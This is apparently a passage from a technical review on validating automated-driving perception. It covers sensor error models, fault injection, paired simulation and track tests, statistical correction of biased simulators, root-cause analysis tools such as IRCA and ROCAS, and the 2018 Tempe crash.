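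Only the third scenario clearly changed the car's speed. Fei and colleagues attribute the first two results to filtering or inertia in the control software, which is plausible for short gaps. However, they describe no link in the model between a miss in one time step and a miss in the next. If the model draws each miss independently, it behaves like detector A in the example above and will rarely produce a long gap unless the probability of a miss is very high. The first two scenarios would then provide little evidence about a camera that loses a dark car for a whole second.

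Fei and colleagues also state that modelling these errors significantly improves the correlation between simulation and physical tests, but present no physical measurements to support this. The earlier correlation study they cite used ideal sensing.

The causal structure is still valuable. In the network, fog reduces both contrast and sharpness, so missed objects and wrong distances become more common together, as they probably do on the road. A table of separate error rates would not show this connection. A developer could keep the structure and estimate the probabilities from recordings, the approach Gansch and colleagues prefer for such networks.

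### Which real degradations the tools can imitate

Engineers can't tell what an injection campaign leaves out without a list of the ways sensors degrade. Possenti and colleagues compiled one from the literature and wrote 94 routines that inject degradations from it into recorded camera images, lidar points and radar scans.

| Cause | Examples | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, ageing laser | 15 | 8 | 3 |
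| Environment | Fog, glare, mud on the lens | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Sensor knocked out of alignment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software inside the sensor | Lost data, wrong timestamps | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combinations | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |

According to Possenti and colleagues, earlier tools cover one type of sensor, or at most camera and lidar, or target the driving software as a whole. Public recordings made in adverse conditions mostly concern weather, so they underrepresent hardware, calibration and software faults. An error model fitted to them would have the same bias. It would also miss slow changes, such as a sensor gradually shifting in its mounting, unless they happened to occur in the recording vehicle.

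The toolkit distinguishes faults that stay the same from faults that vary. A simulated crack or patch of mud keeps its shape for as long as the fault lasts, so it can hide a pedestrian for many frames in a row. The routines for transient faults draw a new pattern in every frame. The toolkit can also simulate the steady weakening of an ageing laser.

Each routine with a graded effect has four levels of severity, from mild to extreme. A few levels follow physical formulas. For fog, the toolkit multiplies the strength of a lidar return from distance r by exp(−2σr), where σ measures the fog's density, and discards returns from beyond the visibility limit of 3.912/σ. A return from half that limit keeps exp(−3.912), or 2%, of its strength. Most of the other levels are estimates, and Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated any of them against sensors with real hardware damage. A car that copes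 with a "severe" lens fault has passed a test that can be repeated on other cars, but nobody knows how many real lenses have worse faults. The same problem arises even with rain, and *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) is devoted to evaluating the credibility of simulated rain in perception tests.

The tool also applies at most one fault to each frame, so faults occur together only in the nine combination routines. Possenti and colleagues derived these routines by joining entries from the other categories, not from observed cases.

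The list helps an engineer argue that a campaign has covered the known types of degradation. It does not show how often each type occurs or how the damaged data affects perception. To estimate the frequencies, a developer would need repair records and inspections of sensors from cars in service.

### What recordings leave out

Rare errors hardly ever appear in the data used for fitting. The 1,000 nuScenes drives total 5.6 hours, or about 280 km at 50 km/h. With one pedestrian encounter every two kilometres, they would contain about 140 encounters. If perception loses a pedestrian for a second in 1 of 10,000 encounters, the chance that the recordings contain even one such gap is about 1 in 70. The fitted model will still assign these gaps a probability, but that probability comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. Smoothing across neighbouring zones doesn't help, because they contain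 no long gaps either.

*PEM* reports an argument by Innes and colleagues that a simulator doesn't need photorealistic images as long as the planner receives errors with the same distribution as real ones. This is right in principle, but the condition is hardest to meet for the long gaps in detection that cause most harm. Clever sampling can find rare simulated crashes more quickly, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate still depends on the fitted error model, which may be wrong.

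Errors in the labels also distort the fit, particularly when people and software have trouble with the same objects. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in dark scenes and the detector misses 50 of them. Human labellers overlook 20 pedestrians, including 15 that the detector missed. The data then show 35 misses among 980 labelled pedestrians, so the estimated miss rate is 3.6% instead of 5%. Developers can reduce this problem by taking ground truth from a separate source. *PEM* mentions a study by Krajewski and colleagues that used drones to record the positions of surrounding vehicles.

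Error models can also fail to capture dependence between errors. A model fitted to the finished object list includes whatever the sensors miss together. If a developer instead fits separate models for camera and lidar, fog no longer affects both at once unless each model includes fog as a condition. Errors on neighbouring objects can also be linked, but *PEM* draws errors for each object separately. When two people walk side by side through glare, a real camera might miss both, but the model will often miss only one, and the planner will brake for the other.

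The recorded car also drove differently from the car under test. If the simulated car brakes late, it gets closer to the pedestrian than the recorded car did, and the model looks up the error rate for the shorter distance. This works if the error rate depends only on distance and visibility. But most recordings of people ten metres ahead probably come from cars that were already moving slowly or standing at a crossing. At 50 km/h the image is more blurred, and hard braking tilts the camera down. The model would then apply error rates from slow or stationary cars to an emergency. Adding speed and braking to the model's conditions would solve this only if someone had recorded the detector during such manoeuvres, for example on a closed track with a dummy.

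### Checking a model on drives it has not seen

Engineers can test an error model by fitting it to some of the recorded drives, using it to generate errors for the others, and comparing these with the errors the detector made on those drives. They should split the recordings by drive, because consecutive frames are so similar that a model fitted to every second frame and tested on the rest would seem more accurate than it is.

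The choice of what to compare matters more than the number of frames. In the earlier example of a detector with many one-frame gaps and a few long ones, comparing miss rates would not reveal any problem with the model. But suppose the held-back drives contain 200 gaps, and the model predicts that about two of them last a second or longer, while the recordings contain about twenty. That difference is far too large to be explained by chance, so the developer would know that the model understates the danger. Similar comparisons can show whether objects disappear together as often in the model as in the recordings, and whether the model is less accurate at night than by day.

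*PEM* describes checking the size and distribution of the errors as the simpler but arguably less effective test, and it reports no comparison of its own three models with drives held back from fitting. Even a model that closely matches the real errors may differ in ways that affect the planner's decisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that better image quality can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small difference in timing can change the result of a test near a braking threshold.

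*PEM* therefore sets a stricter standard, under which an error model is valid only if the car behaves comparably with the model and with its real perception system. Sadeghi and colleagues, whose work *PEM* cites, could check this entirely in simulation. They had fitted their model to a detector running on synthetic sensor data, so they could run the same scenarios with the detector and with the model and compare the car's behaviour. For a model fitted to real recordings, this comparison requires a physical car, and any difference in behaviour may then come from the error model or from how the simulator models brakes and tyres.

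## Running the same test in simulation and on a physical vehicle

Even if an error model matches a detector's recorded mistakes, a real car may not crash where the simulated one does. Engineers can check this with a paired test, running the same ADS through the same scenario in simulation and on a physical vehicle.

### Four possible results

For the running example, engineers could do this on a closed track. They pull a dummy across the car's path, and the same injection tool deletes it from the object list for one second, both in the simulator and in the real car. Suppose they vary the moment of the gap over 100 pairs of runs and get these invented results:

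| | Car hits the dummy on the track | Car stops in time on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Car hits the dummy in simulation | 10 | 2 |
| Car stops in time in simulation | 5 | 83 |

Simulation gives a false alarm in two pairs, where the car crashes only in simulation, and false confidence in five, where it crashes only on the track.

False confidence is the more dangerous error for a safety case, partly because it is harder to notice. People usually investigate a simulated crash and may find it was a false alarm, but they rarely investigate a pass, so a wrong pass can stay hidden until a real car crashes.

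Simulation and track agree in 93 of the 100 pairs, but a simulator in which the car never crashed would agree in 85. Two error rates are more informative. The simulation missed 5 of the 15 track collisions (a third), and 5 of its 88 passes (6%) were wrong. The 6% depends on how hard the scenarios are. If the engineers added 900 easy pairs in which the car always stops, only 0.5% of passes would be wrong, although the simulator would still miss a third of the collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that report all four counts and separate routine scenarios from those near the boundary between pass and fail.

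Developers can make a simulation miss fewer collisions by setting a stricter pass criterion, but it may then fail more runs in which the real car stops safely. If they require the simulated car to stop with at least two metres to spare, the simulation might miss one collision instead of five but raise 17 false alarms instead of two.

The two runs also have to match closely enough to be compared. At 50 km/h, a timing difference of 0.2 seconds shifts the car's position by almost three metres, so it is better to start the gap at a set distance from the dummy than at a set time. Both platforms must use the same definition of a collision and include control runs without the gap.

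### Disagreement without a reality gap

Some disagreements between simulation and track are due to chance. Parallel processes in a simulator may finish in a different order between runs, and the wind or tyre temperature may change on a track. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat simulator non-determinism as a complication in measuring the reality gap, not as part of the gap.

Single runs in simulation and on the track can often give different results even when there is no reality gap. Suppose a car hits the dummy in 30% of runs on both platforms. If engineers run the scenario once on each, the probability that the car stops in simulation but hits the dummy on the track is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. The probability of the reverse is also 21%, so the platforms agree only 58% of the time.

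Two runs on the track would also agree only 58% of the time. Engineers should therefore repeat some track tests and use the agreement between those runs as the standard for the simulator, or run each scenario many times in simulation and on the track and compare the crash rates.

Making the simulator deterministic does not solve the problem. If every run of this scenario is identical and the car happens to stop, the simulated crash rate is zero, even though the true rate is 30%.

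### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies of the reality gap in tests of automated driving. In 179 of these, researchers try to reduce the gap, for instance with more realistic images or sensor models. But an improvement over an earlier simulator does not show that the remaining gap is acceptable. A simulator with a better sensor model can still have pedestrians who react unrealistically.

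Many studies (132) compare simulation directly with reality, but the "reality" is often a recording, which can't show whether the car would have stopped. In 55 studies, the reference used a real scene, sensing and control, and 50 of those included experiments with a physical vehicle or hardware.

The mapping also sorts the studies by what they measured:

| Family of metrics | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 |
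| Behaviour of the ADS | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |

Only 61 studies use at least two of these four families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Twenty-six studies report collision or crash rates, and eight report rates of passed tests or disengagements.

Even a study with all four kinds of measurement may not connect them. A flaw in the simulator matters only if it changes the car's behaviour and that change alters the test's verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many studies establish both links.

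Engineers can test the links by changing the simulation. Suppose the simulated dummy stands out from the background more than the real one does. Engineers could lower its contrast to the measured value and check whether the detector finds it later, whether the car then brakes later, and whether any stops turn into collisions. If none do, they can leave the contrast uncorrected in the scenarios they tested.

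Running the test in several simulators is a weaker check than running it on a physical vehicle. If all the simulators model dry asphalt, their results can match and still be wrong for a damp track.

### Simulated sensor faults repeated on a real vehicle

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected sensor faults into simulated drives and then repeated some of the failures on a physical vehicle. Their tool, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults in Apollo, which combines data from both sensors.

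For each fault, FADE generates 100 traffic scenarios. It first simulates each scenario without the fault and continues only if the car drives safely. It then searches for the most harmful version of the fault using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. A violation counts only if it occurs with the fault but not without it. Violations include collisions, obstructing other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

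In simulation, Apollo was far more sensitive to lidar faults than to camera faults. Turning the lidar out of alignment caused an average of 95 violations in 100 scenarios, compared with 0.6 for the camera.

Tian and colleagues chose five faults for the physical tests. In each of five rounds, they randomly selected ten simulated violations per fault and tried to reproduce them with a vehicle running Apollo 6.0. That makes 50 trials per fault and 250 in all.

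| Fault | How the team produced it | Violations reproduced (range over the five rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Paper over part of the lens | 60% (50–70%) |
| Spots on the lens | Coloured confetti | 62% (50–70%) |
| Displaced lidar | Moved mounting | 80% (70–90%) |
| Turned lidar | Changed angle | 82% (70–90%) |
| Strong light on camera and lidar | High-intensity torch | 92% (80–100%) |

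The averages correspond to 188 reproduced violations in 250 trials, or 75%. Tian and colleagues conclude that the faults have "reliable and deterministic" effects in the real world. "Deterministic" is too strong, because the reproduction rate dropped to 50% in some rounds, but the experiment shows that most of these simulated failures were not just artifacts of the simulator.

It is less certain how much of this success the faults explain. The paper describes fault-free control runs in simulation but none on the physical vehicle. If the real car also committed a violation in 20% of these scenarios without a fault, a covered lens would account for only 40 of the 60 percentage points. For safety, the team replaced other road users with cardboard boxes, which a detector may not recognise as people or cars. The published rates also combine collisions with failures to reach the destination.

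Some of the 62 failed reproductions may be due to chance. The genetic algorithm searches for extreme cases, which may depend on exact timing that a team using paper and confetti cannot repeat.

The larger limitation is that the physical tests cover only cases that failed in simulation. They measure how often a simulated failure is a false alarm (8% to 40%, depending on the fault), but not how often a simulated pass gives false confidence. This gap is largest for the faults that looked harmless, because they produced the most passes. If each simulated violation came from a different scenario, only about 5 in 100 scenarios passed with the lidar turned, while more than 99 in 100 passed with the camera turned. Tian and colleagues did not test the turned camera physically, so their finding that Apollo tolerates a misaligned camera rests on simulation alone.

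### Repeating the passes

To measure false confidence, engineers have to repeat a random sample of simulated passes on a physical vehicle. How many they need depends on the claim. In the earlier night-driving example, the simulated car hit the pedestrian after 40% of gaps, and the safety case allowed up to 55%. The real car would exceed that limit only if it crashed in more than a quarter of the cases in which the simulated car stopped, because 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. If engineers repeat 11 randomly chosen passes and the real car stops every time, they can be 95% confident that it would crash in less than a quarter of all such cases, since 0.75¹¹ is about 0.04.

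Eleven track tests are enough only because the limit is generous. Showing that fewer than 1% of passes are wrong would take about 300 tests without a crash. Either result applies only to the track, with its dummy and road surface.

### A scaled car with corrupted camera images

In an older experiment, *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested every condition both in simulation and on a physical vehicle, including the conditions that passed in simulation. The physical vehicle was a 1:16 scale model that followed the centre of an 11-metre track at up to 5 km/h, without traffic. They recreated the track in a simulator and matched the virtual camera and steering to the real ones.

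Three neural network designs drove the car from camera images. The researchers trained each design twice, once on virtual laps and once on physical ones, so strictly speaking they did not run the same ADS on both platforms. Differences in the results may come partly from the difference in training.

In normal conditions, all six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The steering angles in simulation and on the physical track were statistically indistinguishable, but there was a statistically detectable difference in the car's position in the lane, which ranged from negligible to large depending on the design. The physical car followed a more jagged line, which Stocco and colleagues attribute to noisier images and to a delay, absent from the simulator, before its mechanical parts respond. The measurement may also have contributed, because the researchers had to estimate the physical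 car's position from camera images using another neural network, which had an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide.

A developer who had compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

The researchers then altered the live camera images. They used 19 corruptions, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity. They also ran adversarial attacks, in which an attacker adds a calculated pattern to the images to push the car off course. Adding up the results of the three designs gives:

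| | Stayed on the road | Left the road but recovered | Left the road for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, simulation | 88 | 45 | 152 |
| Corrupted images, physical car | 79 | 15 | 191 |
| Adversarial attack, simulation | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Adversarial attack, physical car | 14 | 0 | 22 |

With corrupted images, 88 laps succeeded in simulation and 79 on the physical track, but these totals are close partly because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. With blurred images, for example, one design stayed on the road in 15 of 25 simulated laps but only 7 physical ones, so at least eight of the simulated passes gave false confidence. Adding up these minimums for every design and class of corruption shows that at least 21 of the 88 simulated passes, or 24%, failed on the physical track, and at least 12 of the 197 simulated failures were false alarms. The true numbers may be higher,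 because disagreements can also cancel out within a class.

Adversarial attacks, by contrast, caused more failures in simulation than on the physical track. At least 10 of the 32 simulated failures did not happen on the track, where one design completed all 12 laps without leaving the road. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images makes the attacks less effective. The same simulator therefore underestimated failures from some corrupted images and overestimated failures from attacks, so developers cannot correct its results with a single safety margin for all injected failures.

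We can't estimate from these results how often a full-size car would pass in simulation and fail on the road. The researchers drove one lap per condition, so chance accounts for some of the disagreements between the simulated and physical tests. And Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a physical test with a scaled car does not by itself show that the result transfers to a full-size one.

Stocco and colleagues also propose reducing the number of physical tests by repeating only those conditions that the simulated car passed but in which the network's uncertainty was above the median. This halves the number of tests almost by definition, so its value depends on how few physical failures would occur in the untested half. A developer who wants to estimate the rate of false confidence still has to sample from both halves.

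### Correcting a biased simulator with paired runs

Paired runs can also improve an estimate of real performance, even if the simulator is wrong. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, a statistical technique that uses a measurement that is easy to collect to reduce the random error in one that is harder to collect.

Let F be the result of a physical run and G the result of the simulated run of the same scenario. Engineers have n such pairs and k additional simulated runs. They estimate the average physical result as

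estimate = mean of F − β × (mean of G in the pairs − mean of G in the additional runs)

If the paired scenarios were easier than usual in simulation, they were probably easier for the real car too. The term in brackets corrects for this, and β sets the strength of the correction. Both means of G have the same expected value, so for any fixed β the correction is zero on average. A simulator that always puts the car two metres too far from other vehicles therefore doesn't bias the estimate.

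The pairs and the additional runs are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(estimate) = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] / n + β² Var(G) / k

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value,

β = k/(n + k) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

and inserting it into the variance gives

Var(estimate) = Var(F)/n × [1 − k/(n + k) × ρ²]

where ρ is the correlation between physical and simulated results. With ρ = 0, simulation contributes nothing. With ρ = 1, each simulated run is worth as much as a physical one.

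Luo and colleagues applied this to 138 paired episodes and 781 additional simulated ones at intersections. For the average nearest distance to another vehicle, the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%, from 1.0374 to 0.1776. Reaching the same precision without simulation would take 138 × 1.0374 / 0.1776, or about 806 physical episodes, which matches their figure of 807 apart from rounding. A perfect correlation would have raised this to at most 138 + 781 = 919. Their stated correlation of 0.995 would give a reduction of 84.1%, whereas the published variances imply a correlation of about 0.988, but this discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion. For the distance from the lane centre, and for both measures on curvy roads, the reductions were between 69.5% and 81.7%.

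The paper mentions no perception failures or crashes in these data. The simulator reconstructs scenes from real drives, and the same driving policy controls the car in simulation and on the road, so in ordinary traffic the simulated car probably stays close to the recorded course. After an injected failure, the simulated car may leave that course, and the simulator then has to generate images and reactions without a recording of them. The correlation could be much lower in those cases, and measuring the difference would require paired simulated and real runs with injected failures.

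Luo and colleagues also report that, for a four-legged robot, the simulated and physical errors in following a commanded speed had a correlation of only 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

The method applies to the 100 invented track tests if F and G are 1 for a collision and 0 for a stop. The car collides in 15% of the track tests and 12% of the paired simulations, and in 10% of the pairs it collides in both. The covariance is therefore 0.10 − 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.082, and the correlation is 0.71. With 10,000 additional simulated runs, β is about 0.77. If the car hits the dummy in 14% of those runs, the estimated track collision rate rises from 15% to 15% + 0.77 × (14% − 12%) ≈ 16.5%.

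The standard error falls from 3.6 to 2.5 percentage points, about as much as it would with 98 more track tests. The correlation between simulated and track results limits how much the ten thousand simulated runs can reduce it. A more accurate simulator would help more than another million runs, which would hardly change the error.

The method fails when crashes are so rare that the real car never has one in the paired runs. The estimated covariance is then zero, so β is zero and the simulated runs drop out of the calculation. Luo and colleagues restrict their claims to averages and describe rare, extreme results and known failure modes as critical but outside their focus. They also assume that the test scenarios are a random sample of those the car will meet in service, but developers often select scenarios that interest them. Correcting for that selection requires transporting results between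 settings, under the assumptions described earlier.

### When the physical test is an imitation too

A track test replaces the simulator's tyres and brakes with real ones, but the dummy, the confetti on the lens and the rain may still be imitations. For rain, engineers have measured how good the imitation is. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* examines artificial rain that nozzles produce in a physical test area, and it cites calibration measurements from two European facilities:

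| Facility | Rainfall setting (mm/h) | Measured rainfall (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 / 25 / 50 | 8.7 / 17.4 / 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 / 50 / 101 / 175 | 19 / 39 / 83 / 139 |

A car that passes a test at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting has therefore driven in about 31 mm/h of rain.

Besides the amount of water, the size and speed of the drops differ, and these also affect a sensor. In one experiment the study cites, a lidar received fewer points from its target as the rainfall setting rose, but the number partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and their distribution. Someone who looked only at the rainfall setting would have concluded that very heavy rain affects a lidar less than heavy rain does.

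The study's method compares artificial rain with about 10,000 samples of drops from real rain. It also checks whether a lidar responds to a target in artificial rain as it did in 728 samples recorded in real rain. The researchers measured 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and rated the possible test paths through it. Even the two paths they recommend differed, with one equivalent to 11.5 mm/h of real rain and the other to 8.3 mm/h. These comparisons don't test whether a car brakes in time.

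This kind of error can mislead engineers about the simulator. Suppose they set both the simulator and the nozzles to 50 mm/h, and the simulated car hits the dummy while the real one stops. They conclude that the simulator gave a false alarm, so they make its rain less harmful to the sensors. But if the nozzles delivered only 31 mm/h along the real car's path, the original simulator may have been right. After the change, the simulated car might stop at 50 mm/h even though the real car would hit the dummy in that much rain. To avoid this, they should set the simulator to the rainfall measured along the car's path.

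## Tracing a single crash back to perception, in simulators and on the road

Injection campaigns and paired tests estimate how often a perception failure leads to a crash. Investigators of a particular crash want to know whether a perception failure was the actual cause of that crash. A large average effect doesn't establish this, because a car can lose a pedestrian from its object list and then hit her for a different reason.

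### The but-for test

The simplest test is whether the crash would have happened without the failure. In a simulator, an engineer can rerun the crash with the pedestrian kept on the object list and everything else unchanged. If the car now stops, the pedestrian's absence from the list caused the crash.

Average effects limit how many crashes could have happened without the perception failure. In the running example, the simulated car hits the pedestrian in 12% of crossings with a gap and 0.2% without one. Out of 1,000 crossings, that is 120 crashes with a gap and about 2 without, so the gap is a but-for cause of at least 98% of the 120 crashes. In Nascimento and colleagues' simulated intersection, the crash rate was 1.3% in the baseline and about 6.4% with missed detections, so up to about a fifth of the crashes in the missed-detection runs might have happened anyway.

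The but-for test gives the wrong answer when either of two failures would have caused the crash on its own. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car's object list omits her for one second, and its worn brakes slow it at 3.5 m/s² instead of 7.

| What the engineer repairs | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Hits her at 39 km/h |
| Object list only | Hits her at 15 km/h |
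| Brakes only | Hits her at 22 km/h |
| Both | Stops in time |

Neither repair alone prevents the collision, so the but-for test leads to the absurd conclusion that neither failure caused it. The test works better when the outcome is impact speed, which each repair lowers. To explain the collision itself, the engineer has to try repairs in combination.

The test also misleads when one failure prevents another from taking effect. Suppose the brakes work, but the object list omits the pedestrian until the car hits her. The planner also has a bug that would have made it ignore her if she had been on the list. Fixing either defect alone would not prevent the crash, but fixing both would, so the reruns give the same pattern as with the worn brakes. Here, though, the planner bug played no part in the crash. An investigator can learn this only from the logs, which show that the planner never received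 the pedestrian.

In 2015, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern refined a definition of actual cause that he had developed with Judea Pearl. The refined definition handles both cases because it lets the analyst hold other facts at the values they had in the real event. In that event, the planner did not ignore a listed pedestrian. If the analyst keeps that fact fixed and restores her to the list, the car stops, so the gap is a cause. No similar test makes the planner's bug a cause, since the car cannot brake for someone who isn't on the list. In the case with the worn brakes, the two failures together are the cause, and each is part of it.

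The distinction between the two patterns matters less for a safety case than it would in court, because the planner's bug still has to be fixed even though it did not cause this crash. If the developer repairs only perception, the bug will cause a later crash.

### Replacing one component with a perfect one

Engineers can't apply the but-for test to driving software just by deleting a suspicious output, because the next component needs an input. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) solves this by replacing the output with an ideal one. The simulator has data on where every object is and how it will move, so it can supply the output that a faultless perception component would have produced. It can do the same for the prediction component, which estimates where other road users will go. For the control component, it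 moves the car along the planned path.

Their tool starts from a simulated run in which the car collides or breaks a rule:

1. It replaces every component except the planner with an ideal substitute and reruns the scenario. If the violation still occurs, it reports the planner as the cause.
2. Otherwise it replaces perception, prediction, control and localization one at a time, and reports the first component whose replacement prevents the violation.
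3. It then searches for the last moment at which that component could have started to work correctly and still prevented the violation.

In the running example, the search in step 3 would end at the last frame in which the car still had about 14 metres to stop. For the planner, the tool instead reports the first planned path that breaks a rule.

Wan and colleagues tested the tool on Apollo with eight real bugs, six of them from Apollo's public record of software changes, and with a separate set of injected faults. It identified the right component every time, and the right output every time except for one injected control fault, where it was off by less than a second. Each analysis took about 20 minutes or less, whereas an experienced researcher on the team often needed half a day or more to understand one run.

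The perfect score is limited evidence about perception because seven of the eight real bugs were in the planner. A tool that always output "planner" would have scored 88%. The only other evidence on perception comes from faults the team injected itself.

The tool has no ideal planner, because nobody knows an algorithm that is sure to find the best path in time. Step 1 therefore attributes a collision to the planner by elimination, when it would have occurred however well the other components worked. If a pedestrian jumps out two metres in front of the car, the tool attributes the collision to the planner, even though the planner could not have prevented it. Wan and colleagues recognise that no planner can avoid a collision once the car is closer to an obstacle than its braking distance, but step 1 does not check for this.

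Perfect perception is also a demanding standard of comparison, which can hide faults in the planner. A planner might crash whenever an object's position is wrong by 20 centimetres. It would drive flawlessly with perfect perception, so the tool would attribute every crash to perception. But real sensors always have errors of that size, so the sensible repair is to make the planner more tolerant. Engineers could check for this by swapping in a perception component with ordinary errors instead of a perfect one.

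Finally, the tool relies on the assumption that a single component is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this with a figure of 18,000 miles between the times a Waymo car had to hand over control. They argue that if one bug has a 1 in 18,000 chance of appearing in a given mile, two have only a 1 in 18,000² chance of coinciding. But this calculation holds only if the bugs appear independently, and fog or darkness can trigger several at once.

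### Finding several faulty modules

A perception system has many modules, and faults in several of them can combine to make it miss a single object. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed a method called IRCA to find the causes of such failures. They presented it in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* at NDSS, a computer security conference.

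In one example, Autoware failed to report a traffic cone. The cone could have reached the object list by three routes. On one of them, a neural network detects objects in the lidar data, and a validation module is meant to discard unreliable detections. The network sometimes missed the cone, and when it did detect the cone, the validation module mistakenly discarded the detection. Correcting only one of these modules would not have put the cone on the list, so a but-for test applied to each module separately would have identified neither as a cause.

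The other two routes also failed. Any one of the three would have been enough to report the cone, so an engineer can fix the problem by repairing one complete route.

Wherever routes meet, IRCA replaces the output of one incoming route with the correct objects. If the cone then appears, the fault lies on that route and IRCA drops the others from the search. It then divides the route in half and corrects the first half. If the failure remains, the second half contains a fault. IRCA examines the first half separately either way, because a fault in the second half may have hidden the effect of one in the first.

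Wang and colleagues compared IRCA with the tool by Wan and colleagues on injected faults and on real faults that developers had reported for Autoware. Precision is the share of flagged modules that were at fault, and recall is the share of faulty modules that the method flagged.

| Faults in Autoware | IRCA: precision / recall | Wan and colleagues' tool: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults, 7 groups | 95.8% / 95.1% | 89.3% / 56.0% |
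| One injected fault, 6 groups | 96.1% / 97.5% | 91.2% / 91.2% |
| Two injected faults, 6 groups | 87.7% / 89.8% | 86.0% / 43.0% |

The older tool's recall is 43% with two faults because of its design. It names only one module, so it can find at most half of a pair. Wan and colleagues also built it to compare whole components, such as perception and planning, rather than the modules inside perception.

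IRCA's high scores on real faults count only the best-matching route. If a method has to name the faulty modules on all routes, IRCA's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) drops from 97% to 78% in the configuration with camera and lidar. Repairing one route is enough for a developer who only wants the system to detect the cone again, but not for one who claims three independent ways of detecting cones, because the other two routes are still broken.

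Wang and colleagues limit IRCA to faults that are each enough to keep the failure going along a route. They report finding no case in Autoware where faults caused a failure only in combination, and they leave such cases to future work.

The researchers also tested IRCA on a physical car with one lidar and one camera. During a drive through a small community, the car failed to detect a traffic cone 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian 13 metres ahead who was standing close to a parked car. IRCA traced the missed pedestrian to the module that groups lidar points into objects. When the researchers corrected that module's output, the pedestrian appeared in the car's list of detected objects. The cone appeared only when they corrected the neural network and the validation module together.

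These are real perception failures with a tested explanation, which is rare. However, there are only two, and the outcome in both was an object list, not a crash. Whether the car would have hit the pedestrian also depends on the planner and the brakes.

IRCA can also show that perception isn't at fault. In a simulation, Autoware stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if the ramp were an obstacle. Correcting the perception modules made no difference. The researchers then found that the planner was reading unfiltered lidar points, which included the ramp, in addition to the finished object list. Autoware's developers confirmed the bug.

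### Changing the scene and then the settings

An investigator can also ask what in the surroundings triggered the crash. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) changes the scene first and then the software's settings. In one example, a car stops unexpectedly in a roundabout, where another driver could hit it from behind. A neural network estimates from the camera image the probability that the car should brake, and the software brakes fully if the estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looks enough like a red traffic light to produce an estimate of about 0.2.

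ROCAS first replays the accident in a simulator and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, in this case removing the truck. It then compares the messages between software modules in the runs with and without the accident to find the first module to behave differently. Finally, it puts the truck back and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident, finding that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough.

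Narrowing the search to one module matters because Apollo has 1,114 settings. Without this step, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, which earlier studies had explained. ROCAS found the responsible setting for 10 types. In the other two, the cars had no function that could have prevented the accident, such as one for avoiding a vehicle that approaches from the side. Three types account for 116 of the 144 accidents, and all three concern prediction or planning. Perception was the first module to deviate in only four types, which account for 14 accidents, including both types that ROCAS could not solve.

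A setting isn't necessarily wrong just because changing it would have prevented an accident. In another type of accident, the car stopped because it recognised a traffic light that applied to a different road. ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, but a car that brakes only when it is 90% sure may drive through real red lights. Feng and colleagues checked for new hazards in 200 scenarios and found none, but these scenarios were slight alterations of the original accidents. They say that ROCAS can help to adjust settings but doesn't repair them, and that a person still has to work out why the accident happened.

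ROCAS also requires the car to behave almost as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, it could "prevent" any collision by never letting the car start. The condition is reasonable for finding a bad setting, but it excludes in advance the explanation that the car was already driving too fast for the conditions when it reached the scene.

Feng and colleagues say they used simulated accidents because companies generally keep the data from real ones to themselves and physical experiments would often be too expensive. Data storage is not an obstacle, since the last 30 seconds before an accident took up only about 30 megabytes.

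### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an automated vehicle had killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had registered. Wan and colleagues summarise this reconstruction to motivate their tool.

The car's perception system detected the woman more than five seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the history of her movement, and without it the prediction component could not determine that she was crossing. At 1.5 seconds before the collision, the software classified her as an unknown stationary object and planned a path around her. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the collision.

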